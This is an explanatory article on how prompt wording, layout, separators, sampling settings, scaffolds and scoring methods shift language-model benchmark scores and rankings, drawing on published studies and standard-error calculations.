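# How prompts, sampling and scaffolding change language-model evaluation results

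## What besides the model determines an evaluation score?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An evaluation consists of a set of questions or tasks and a procedure for turning the model's responses into a numerical score. A benchmark is a published evaluation that many people run. Developers publish benchmark scores in technical reports and system cards (documents describing a new model's abilities and risks). People then cite these scores in product comparisons and policy debates.

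An evaluation score depends on the model, the benchmark and many choices made by the evaluator. These include the wording of the prompt, the settings under which the model writes its answer, the software around the model and the rule that marks the answer right or wrong. People tend to leave these choices out when they quote a score, as in "model X scores 60% on benchmark Y". A *nuisance factor* is a feature of the test set-up that can change the score although the evaluator does not want to measure it. We can see where such factors enter by following a single *item*, meaning one question or task in an evaluation, from the stored file to the final score.

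### A multiple-choice question

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each stored item contains the question, four options and a note of which option is correct. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why so many benchmarks use this format. A correct free-text answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. A simple program can mark answers chosen from four lettered options.

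The evaluator first turns each stored item into a prompt using a *prompt template*, the fixed text and layout that surround the item. The template determines whether the options are labelled "(A)" or "A)", whether the instruction comes before or after the question, and whether the model is told to reason before it answers. Many set-ups add a system message, a standing instruction that precedes everything else. The evaluator may also put *few-shot examples*, a handful of solved examples, before the item, and must then decide how many to use, which ones and in what order.

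The score also depends on the answer format. The template can ask for only a letter, or for reasoning followed by a final line in a set form. With some models, the evaluator can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option and count the most likely one as its answer. Biderman and colleagues point out that many APIs, the interfaces through which outside programs call a commercial model, do not reveal these probabilities. Evaluators using those APIs have to rely on what the model writes.

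A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the *temperature* controls how random the choice among them is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Outputs can still differ between runs, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes. One cause is how a provider's computers batch requests. For models that reason at length, the evaluator also chooses a level of reasoning effort and a maximum output length.

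Finally, a rule or program finds the answer in the model's text, a step called *answer extraction*. On GPQA-Diamond, this is usually done with a search pattern, such as one that looks for the letter after the word "Answer". The item scores 1 if the pattern finds the correct letter and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer written as "the second option is right" may score 0.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, compared four public code libraries that all implement GPQA-Diamond. The questions were the same in all of them. The defaults were not:

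| Library | What the template contains | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval (EleutherAI) | Question and options, then "Let's think step by step" | None | 0 for models behind an API |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Instruction to reason first and to end with a line such as "Answer: B" | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Question and options, then a request for the letter | None | 1.0 |
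| openbench (Groq) | Instruction to end with a line such as "Answer: B", no request to reason | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI reports that developers' published scores on this benchmark nevertheless agree with those from independent runs, so a different set-up does not necessarily change the score.

### A coding-agent task

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Each item consists of a copy of the project's code, a written description of the problem and tests that the repaired code must pass. A language model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. The *scaffold* is the software that gives the model tools, manages its context (the text it receives as input at each step) and determines when it stops. Many papers call this a harness.

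The scaffold sends the model the problem description and a list of available tools. The model replies with a command, such as a search for a function in the code. The scaffold runs the command in an isolated environment, adds the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it is finished or the run reaches a limit. A scoring program then runs the tests on the changed code, and the item counts as solved if they pass.

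Agent evaluations involve every choice from the multiple-choice case, since the scaffold has its own prompt template and sampling settings. Evaluators also decide which tools the model gets, how the scaffold describes them, what happens when the record of past commands grows too long for the context, and how much time and how many tokens the agent can use. An agent that would have succeeded with another twenty minutes scores 0, the same as one that made no progress. The environment can also fail. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble.

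Evaluators can score code by running tests, but many tasks have no such mechanical check. For these, they often use a *judge*, a language model that scores another model's output. The judge has its own prompt and settings, which can also affect the score.

The company that hosts the model can also affect the score. Several companies may offer the same open model, and Epoch AI found that some cut answers off before the advertised length limit or returned error messages instead of answers. If an evaluator counts these responses as failures, the score drops for reasons unrelated to the model.

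With agents, it is less obvious which features are a nuisance. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) separates two things an evaluator might want to rank: the underlying model and the *model–scaffold system*, which is a model together with one particular scaffold. If a model works unusually well with one scaffold, the good match is a source of error for a researcher who wants to know which model is stronger in general, but it is part of what a company is paying for when it chooses a coding product that comes with that scaffold.

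### From item scores to a reported number

If the model attempts each item once, the score is the share of items solved. This estimates *pass@1*, the probability that a single attempt at an item succeeds, averaged over items. An evaluator can estimate pass@1 more precisely by having the model attempt each item several times and averaging the results. An item solved in 3 of 10 attempts then contributes 0.3.

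Different ways of combining attempts measure different things, so the same model can get different scores. Pass@k counts an item as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the probability that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. An evaluator who instead takes the most frequent answer from many attempts might well record a failure on the same item, if one particular wrong answer comes up more often than the right one.

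The score also depends on how results are averaged. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, has more questions in some subjects than in others. Biderman and colleagues report that averaging over questions and averaging over subjects give results several percentage points apart.

Evaluators need to state a score's *estimand*, the exact quantity it should estimate, including the settings over which it should hold. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two estimands that are often reported simply as "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is performance on the specific questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The same ambiguity exists for every other part of the set-up. For example, accuracy with one prompt template is a different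 quantity from accuracy across the templates a competent evaluator might have written, and readers can't tell from a bare percentage which one is meant.

### The ordinary standard error

The *standard error* of a score is the standard deviation that the score would show if the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times. For a score p on n items, with one attempt per item and marks of 0 or 1, the usual formula is

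standard error = √(p(1−p)/n).

If a model solves 60% of 500 items, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 55.7% to 64.3%. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the same score would have a standard error of 3.5 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it requires four times as many items.

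Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. He splits the variance of the score into two parts, one due to the random draw of items and the other due to randomness in the model's answers. Repeating the evaluation in this sense means drawing new items and running the model again.

The share of a score's uncertainty that comes from randomness in the model's answers, rather than from the choice of items, varies between models. If a hypothetical model has a 60% chance of solving any item, its score will vary between reruns on the same 500 items with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If another model always solves the same 60% of the wider population of items and never solves the rest, its score will change only when new items are drawn, again with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The formula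 gives this total for both models without separating the two sources. Real models lie somewhere between these extremes, so the formula overstates the uncertainty for anyone who cares only about these 500 items. NIST makes the same point about benchmark accuracy.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which is not true when several questions refer to the same passage. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one.

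The 2.2-point error bar is calculated only from p and n. It leaves out the template, temperature, scaffold and judge because they were the same for all 500 items and so produced no visible spread among the item scores. It therefore covers only the choice of items and the randomness of one run under one fixed set-up. An error bar that also covers prompts and scaffolds needs data from more than one of each.

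### Noise, shifts and faults

Suppose two evaluators test the same model on the same 500 items. The first reports 60% and the second reports 57%. This 15-item difference could have arisen in at least three ways.

The set-ups may have been identical, and the model's score lower only because of random variation between runs. Averaging over more attempts per item reduces this variation.

The second evaluator may instead have used another template, with which the model really does solve fewer items. Extra runs would then only confirm more firmly that one template yields 60% and the other 57%. Both scores are correct, but they measure slightly different things. Whether to report the average over templates or the better of the two depends on the purpose of the test.

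The model may also have answered just as well as before, but the extraction rule missed 15 correct answers because they came in an unexpected format. It would be a mistake to average this scoring error together with good data or treat it as a property of the model. The remedy is to read the outputs, find the error and rescore the items.

The totals alone don't show which of these happened, so the explanations are easy to confuse. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives an example from MMLU. One of its five prompt variants lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models wrote at length and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that variant and found that prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the overall score. Had he kept it and marked the unfinished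 responses as wrong, the figure would have been 70%. Readers would have concluded that the models were extremely sensitive to wording, when the problem was mostly how the pipeline handled long answers.

### Repeatable and general results

Evaluators often hold nuisance factors fixed, using one template, one temperature and one scaffold for every model. Anyone who copies the set-up should then get the same score, within random variation. But many other settings would have been equally reasonable, and repeating the test under the fixed one gives no information about how models would score under the others.

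The difference matters most for rankings. Hardy and colleagues observe that a system can behave consistently within one scaffold while its rank depends heavily on that scaffold. Readers can easily overlook the problem in published error bars, since a narrow interval looks like a sign of careful work. Some benchmarks base their intervals only on repeated runs of the same items under the same settings, which omits even the uncertainty from the choice of items that the ordinary formula includes. Messing advises readers to treat such an interval as a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

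## How far do prompt wording, layout and examples move scores?

Some researchers report that changing the prompt template moves accuracy by about one percentage point, while others report changes of more than seventy points. They tested different models and made different assumptions about which prompt changes shouldn't affect scores.

### Equivalent layouts

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of layout alone. They treated a prompt as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the item's text. They counted layouts as equivalent if the only differences were in separators, spacing, capitalization or the numbering of options. "Passage: ..." and "PASSAGE - ..." are therefore equivalent, but "Text: ..." is not equivalent to either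 because its descriptor is different. They used only separators and spacings that are common in prompts.

FormatSpread picks equivalent layouts at random and estimates the *spread*, which is the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst of them. Testing every layout on every item would require too many answers from the model, so FormatSpread works in small batches. It keeps a running estimate of each layout's accuracy, with a margin of uncertainty that shrinks as results come in. Before each batch, it draws a random value from each layout's range of plausible accuracies and tests the layout with the highest draw. Most batches therefore go to layouts that look good or that have had little testing. FormatSpread uses half of its answers to find the best layout this way and the other half to find the worst. With 320 layouts and a total of 51,200 answers, its estimate came within one point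 of the true spread, compared with four points when the answers were divided equally among the layouts.

In the best-known result, LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, scored 76 points higher with one prompt layout than with an equivalent one. This was an extreme case. The researchers tested several models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten random layouts per task, and the median spread in scores was 7.5 points. Still, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 set-up.

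Very small changes can cause the large jumps. Removing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% on a task that asks whether a passage contains a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Most changes had much smaller effects. When Sclar and colleagues altered one element of a layout at a time, 11% of the changes moved accuracy by five points or more, or 24% under a stricter scoring rule. They also could not predict which changes would matter. If one small change raised accuracy, a further change was no more likely than chance to raise it again.

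Spreads from different studies are hard to compare because the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of layouts tried. With 320 layouts instead of ten, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The scoring rules for the two models also differed, so this comparison is rough.

Layout also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so a significance test under a single layout could have supported either conclusion. Sclar and colleagues also found that a layout that suits one model may not suit another, so using one good layout for every model would not solve the problem. They recommended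 reporting the range of scores across plausible layouts, but accepted that a single layout is enough for someone building a product around one model who only needs a prompt that works.

### The order of examples and the character between them

Sclar and colleagues kept the few-shot examples and their order fixed, but these can also affect scores. Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that reordering the same examples can cause large swings in accuracy, and that the best order for one model often doesn't work well for another. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this work and a later finding by Bertsch and colleagues (2024) that models given hundreds of examples become much less sensitive to their order. Because scores can depend on the prompt, Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) call for evaluating models with multiple prompts (*State of What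 Art? A Call for Multi-Prompt LLM Evaluation*).

Su and colleagues then changed the single character that separates one example from the next, leaving the questions and examples as they were. They tried 30 separators, including the comma, the hash sign, the question mark and the line break. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and the spread on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model | MMLU, best separator | MMLU, worst separator | MMLU spread | ARC-Challenge spread |
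|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% | 33.7% | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% | 41.5% | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% | 30.8% | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 2.6 |

The researchers could put any of the three smaller models first on MMLU by choosing the separator. The scores of the commercial model GPT-4o varied the most, from 33.0% with a question mark as the separator to 78.6% with an "@" sign.

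These gaps are between the best and worst of 30 separators, some of them odd. Few evaluators would separate examples with a question mark, and GPT-4o's 33.0% was far below its average of 69.3% over all the separators. The conventional line break was among the best separators across models. But the choice between ordinary separators can also matter. On a task that sorts bank customers' messages by topic, Llama-3.1-8B could score anywhere from about 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. The spreads on ARC-Challenge were much smaller, so the same models can be sensitive on one benchmark and fairly steady on another.

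To investigate why the separator between examples affects scores, Su and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B look up a word in a list of examples and measured how much weight the model internally put on the relevant entry. The weight was 25% higher when the examples were separated by line breaks than by spaces. A poor separator seems to make it harder for the model to tell where the useful example begins and ends.

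### Typos, padding, personas and paraphrases

Most of this work used small or old models, which left open whether the problem would disappear as models improved. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

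The researchers made 15 kinds of change to the questions of eight existing benchmarks. They sorted the changes into four groups:

- Word-level changes include typos, missing function words such as "the", words split or run together, and stray spaces.
- Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds material such as a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory rewording.
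- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

A change counted as preserving the meaning if it left the correct answer the same and kept all the information needed to find it. A language model checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest word-level changes and found five that failed this test. Three human experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with the model in 94% of cases.

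Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The table gives the drop in score, in percentage points, from the most damaging change in each group, averaged over these six benchmarks, with no few-shot examples in the prompt.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
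| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The study's summary highlights a loss of "up to about 21%", which is the 21.6-point drop in the bottom row. Putting quotation marks around the prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%, roughly what guessing would achieve. With few-shot examples in the prompt, the same quotation marks left it at 10.7%, well below guessing. A model that misunderstood every question would still get some right by luck, so many of those responses probably contained no answer the scoring program could find.

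Each figure reports the worst change in its group, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. For Claude Opus 4.5, stray runs of spaces lowered the score by 6.5 points and typos by 4.3, but running words together lowered it by 1.9 and extra spaces around punctuation by 0.2. The figures are also averages over benchmarks with very different losses. When the researchers recalculated GPT-5's paraphrase loss on random resamples of the six benchmarks, the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

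Typo tests measure how well a model handles damaged text. The typo setting in Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of being altered. No evaluator would publish a benchmark in that state, although users may well type that way. Paraphrase tests are a better guide to how much a published score depends on an arbitrary choice of words, because the evaluator might have written the paraphrase instead. GPT-5 was the only model whose score fell by more than about one point on paraphrased questions, and the two Llama-3.1 models scored two or three points higher. These results call for some caution because GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases and, as Romanou and colleagues point out, may have put the questions into standard phrasing that is easy for other models.

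The other two benchmarks ask for written solutions, and the researchers ran two open models on them. On HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short programs, word-level changes reduced Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model copied the prompt's broken spacing into its code, which then would not run. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the same model's score rose from 53.8% to 65.6% when the prompt contained added material. The direction of an effect can therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

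Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models, but not the commercial ones, on each benchmark before and after each change. A single change altered the order in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two neighbouring models. They also calculated rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order and one swap between neighbours among six models gives 0.94. Without few-shot examples, the average correlation was 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation but only 0.63 after padding with line breaks, which is a substantial reordering.

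Finally, the study estimated how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers comes from the prompt. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Var(Y) = (variance between items in average correctness) + (average variance within an item across versions of its prompt).

Within-item variance is zero for an item that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and highest for one that it gets right in half of the versions. It made up about half of the total variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

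These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version of each item only once. The calculation attributes a changed answer to the prompt even if the answer would have changed when the same prompt was rerun. In an extreme case, if a model had a 60% chance of solving every item regardless of wording, the calculation would attribute nearly all the variation in its results to prompts. Romanou and colleagues used temperature 0 for Claude Opus 4.5, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The shares also depend on the changes the researchers chose, since harsher changes would have produced more within-item variance. The shares describe correctness on single items, so they are not comparable with Messing's 2.7%, which is a share of the uncertainty in a whole benchmark score.

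### Answers gained and answers lost

An average score can stay stable while many individual answers change, if changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM, counted the two kinds of change separately. It used 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems. One language model reworded each problem, and another discarded any rewording that changed the correct answer, which left about 20 versions per problem. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters then answered the original and every remaining rewording once, at temperature 0, and a judge marked the answers.

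The researchers calculated a worst-case score, which counts a problem as solved only if the model solved the original and every rewording, and a best-case score, which counts it if the model solved at least one version. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, with a worst case of 38.2% and a best case of 99.2%. Across all models and benchmarks, the average gap between worst and best was 74.7 points.

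Phi-4's worst-case score of 38% counts a problem as failed if the model fails on any of about 20 wordings, so it does not mean that a single wording used throughout could have produced that score. If each of 20 rewordings had an independent 5% chance of spoiling a correct answer, 64% of the correct answers would fail at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), although any single rewording would preserve 95% of them. Phi-4 lost 59% of its correct answers by this measure. Thakur and colleagues also varied the number of rewordings per problem. With the full set, the result changed at least once on 67% of problems. A single random rewording changed the result on 30% of those, or about one problem in five, and some of these changes would cancel out in an average score.

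The study concludes that sensitivity to wording does not decrease as models improve, because strong models lose far more answers than they gain. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that already solves 95% of the problems can gain at most five points but lose up to 95. The study's own figures suggest the opposite when losses are measured as a share of each model's correct answers. On GSM8K, the two strongest models lost about 60% of their correct answers to at least one rewording, while the three weakest lost between 91% and 97%.

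Some kinds of rewording or reformatting did much more damage than others. Turning a problem into a series of smaller questions broke 48.9% of correct answers, while adding blank space broke 11.7%. Blank space changes no words, which suggests that many answers change under almost any disturbance. The most harmful kinds of change were largely the same across models. Answers given with high confidence broke less often, but rewordings still broke 18.5% of them.

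It is less certain that all the rewordings were fair. Models validated the rewordings and marked the answers, and no human checked their work. Thakur and colleagues call this the most important open question about their numbers. Some of their transformations deliberately remove content or add ambiguity, and the validator is meant to reject versions that go too far. In the paper's opening example, Phi-4 fails a problem about the thickness of four books by replying that it has insufficient information. The part of the rewording printed there contains only questions about the books, with no measurements. If the full version also lacked measurements, Phi-4's reply was correct. When the researchers used other models to write, validate and mark, the average share of problems lost fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%, although the ranking of models by fragility hardly changed.

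### Size, reasoning and clearer instructions

Larger models are less sensitive to some prompt changes but not to others. In the Brittlebench results, padding lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by about twice as many points as Llama-3.1-70B's, but word-level damage lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points, regardless of size. Su and colleagues' figures for separators are mixed, although they conclude that scale does not help. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the spread in Llama-3.1's scores across separators slightly on MMLU and by more than half on ARC-Challenge, but raised it from 29 to 40 points on a test of common-sense questions.

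Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models and found that sensitivity falls with size. It was also lower in models trained to follow instructions, in prompts with few-shot examples, and in models that use all their parameters for every token rather than a selected part. They calculated how much each combination of words in a question pushes the model towards the correct answer, then measured sensitivity by how far these contributions shifted when the template changed, not by changes in accuracy. Even when the model gave the same answer under both templates, 60–80% of the important contributions reversed or changed greatly in size. A larger model can therefore be less sensitive by this measure and still change its answers often enough to move a score.

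In the one direct test, reasoning before answering made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly less sensitive to typos, missing function words and extra spaces. Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised the model's accuracy overall and reduced its average loss on the altered questions from 2.8 to 2.4 points. In their main results, the same three changes lowered its accuracy by more, 4.3 to 6.5 points. The gap could arise because the reasoning test left out every question for which the program could not extract an answer, or because it pooled the questions instead of averaging the benchmarks. The test is also weak evidence about models that reason at length by default, and GPT-5, which can do so, ran with its reasoning turned down.

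Some sensitivity may come from underspecified prompts, which Pecher and colleagues (2026) examine. These prompts leave out information the model needs. If a prompt does not specify where one example ends or what form the answer should take, the model has to infer it from the layout, and a new layout can lead to a different inference. The separator experiment partly supports this explanation. When Su and colleagues added a line naming the separator, Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score over all separators rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. On the common-sense questions, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. Other gains were only a few points, and a higher average does not necessarily mean a smaller spread. Training a model on data with randomly varied separators did not help. Underspecification cannot explain all the sensitivity, since typos still lowered scores on Brittlebench, where the prompts specified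 exactly where to put the answers.

A more general explanation comes from Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, who studied models of up to 4 billion parameters. A model converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and transforms it layer by layer before it predicts a token. For two prompts with the same meaning, Liu and Chu derive the approximate limit

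|Δ log p| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖Δh‖,

where Δ log p is the difference in the log probability of the correct answer, Δh is the difference between the two hidden states, and the gradient measures how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in the hidden state. An image classifier that they examined for comparison moved pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. The language models moved equivalent prompts further apart, so the limit grew. A high limit allows a large difference without requiring one, so this shows why equivalent prompts *can* produce different answers, and does not predict how often they will. The researchers also forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, which reduced the sensitivity.

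Careful templates can keep the effect small. Messing varied only the wording around the questions, keeping the task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method the same. Accuracy across his four MMLU variants ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, a gap of 1.4 points, which is smaller than one standard error for a score of 85% on 500 items. Su and colleagues found spreads of 16 to 46 points on the same benchmark when they varied the separator. The models and set-ups differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the prompts, but the choice of variants clearly matters. Messing's range is probably more relevant for comparing published scores from competent evaluators. It comes from a single benchmark, though, and an evaluator with a new task or an unfamiliar model would have to try several templates to know whether it applies.

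## How much of that movement comes from answer formats and scoring?

A new prompt template can lower a model's score either because the model gives worse answers or because the scoring method fails to count answers that are just as good. Most experiments on prompt wording report only the final score, which combines the two effects.

### Four ways to score one item

Multiple-choice tests show the problem most clearly, because evaluators can score the same item in several ways. The table uses a made-up item, "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?", with the options A. Oxygen, B. Carbon dioxide, C. Nitrogen and D. Argon. It shows how one hypothetical model could fare under four scoring methods. The names of the first three methods come from *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024).

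| Method | Does the prompt list the options? | What decides the model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol scoring | Yes | The most probable letter | A, wrong |
| Cloze scoring | No | The most probable option text, adjusted for length | B, wrong |
| Hybrid scoring | Yes | The most probable option text, adjusted for length | C, right |
| Generated text | Yes | The letter a program finds in the model's reply | No letter found, marked wrong |

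Under symbol scoring, the model might give the letter A a probability of 31% and C 28%, because it slightly favours A regardless of the question.

For cloze scoring, the evaluator adds each option's text to the bare question and calculates the probability of that text. Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, since every further token multiplies in another number below 1. Evaluators therefore often compare the average log probability per token:

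score of an option = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L,

where L is the number of tokens in the option and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Suppose "nitrogen" has a probability of 25%. "Carbon" has a probability of 10%, and "dioxide" then follows with a probability of 95%. The full text "carbon dioxide" has a probability of 9.5%, so nitrogen would win without the adjustment. With it, carbon dioxide has a per-token average of √0.095, or about 31%, and wins.

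Once the prompt lists the options, the probability of "nitrogen" might rise far above that of any other option, so hybrid scoring gives the right answer. If the same model writes a reply instead, it might produce "Nitrogen, at about 78%." A program that searches for a letter after the word "Answer" would find none and record a failure, though a human reader would mark the reply correct.

The differences can be just as large for real models. On ARC-Challenge, the open model Yi-34B scored 61.5% under cloze scoring, 83.0% under hybrid scoring and 90.7% under symbol scoring. Llama-2-7B did best under cloze scoring, at 46.3%, compared with 38.7% under hybrid and 42.4% under symbol. At the time, ARC-Challenge was usually scored by the cloze method and MMLU by the symbol method.

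### Favoured letters and positions

Alzahrani and colleagues tested 11 open models from 2023 to see whether small changes to a multiple-choice benchmark would alter the models' ranking. They varied the order of the options, the symbols that label them, the scoring method, the few-shot examples and the instructions.

Every model favoured certain options regardless of their content. One way to measure this bias is to calculate the share of questions the model gets right when the correct answer is A, then do the same for B, C and D. Without bias, the four shares should be about equal, so their standard deviation indicates how biased the model is. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 16 percentage points for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 3 for Llama-2-70B.

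The researchers also moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.8% | 66.4% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 23.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46.4% | 30.8% | 69.4% | 50.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 61.1% | 41.8% | 62.2% | 75.1% | 57.7% |
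| Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 52.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 60.4% |
| Yi-34B | 73.4% | 66.2% | 75.2% | 78.1% | 73.9% |

The study is best known for finding that small changes can move a model by up to eight places on MMLU. That figure comes from a test in which every correct answer was B, where Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from tenth to second. When every correct answer was A, Llama-2-7B rose from last place to first.

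These rankings show how strong the bias was, but they are a poor guide to how far an ordinary leaderboard might be wrong. Nobody would publish a test where A is always correct, because a model that always answered "A" would get full marks. When Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options at random across all of MMLU, no model moved by more than two places, though all 11 lost accuracy, by between 1.3 and 9.7 points. One possible reason is that some questions have options such as "all of the above", which stop making sense in a new position. The models may also have been trained on the questions in their original order, but the researchers could not check this because the training data are not public.

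An option like "all of the above" can stop making sense when answer choices are shuffled, so the researchers edited three MMLU subjects by hand and shuffled the choices in those subjects separately. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth. But the three subjects contain only about 300 questions, which gives each score a standard error of nearly three points, so chance may explain some of the reordering.

Other changes to the answer format had large and uneven effects. Replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols lowered the score of Microsoft's Phi-2 by 24.6 points but that of Llama-2-70B by only 2.8. Switching MMLU from symbol to cloze scoring moved Yi-6B from third to eighth and narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 32 points to 9. Changing the instructions had much less effect. With no few-shot examples in the prompt, removing the subject name or writing "Correct Answer:" instead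 of "Answer:" changed no model's accuracy by more than 1.4 points.

Researchers disagree about whether the bias comes mainly from the options' letters or their positions. Zheng and colleagues (2023) blamed the letters. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters with rare symbols, then shuffled the symbols and the option texts separately. The bias remained and changed unpredictably, so they could not say how much each cause contributes. Cloze scoring nearly removes the bias because the prompt contains no options to favour, but most models score much lower under it. Alzahrani and colleagues recommended hybrid scoring as a compromise, though they accepted that it does not make rankings fully stable.

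### Does prompt sensitivity disappear under better scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity is an artifact of rigid scoring. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and three commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates that GPT-4o wrote by paraphrasing. They did not test three of the open models on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, because the texts were too long for them. The multiple-choice templates differ in how they label the options, such as "[A]" or "Option 1", and in how they ask for the answer. One ends with "Response:" and another requests a sentence of the form "I have chosen option [choice]".

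The researchers then scored the results in two ways. First, they used each benchmark's conventional method, which for multiple choice meant comparing the probabilities of the options. They could do this only for the open models. Second, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the tested model's written reply, and asked it to judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

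With conventional scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, the rate expected from guessing, to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with conventional scoring and half a point with the judge.

The model rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated the average correlation between the rankings. The table compares the two methods on the same set of models for each benchmark.

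| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
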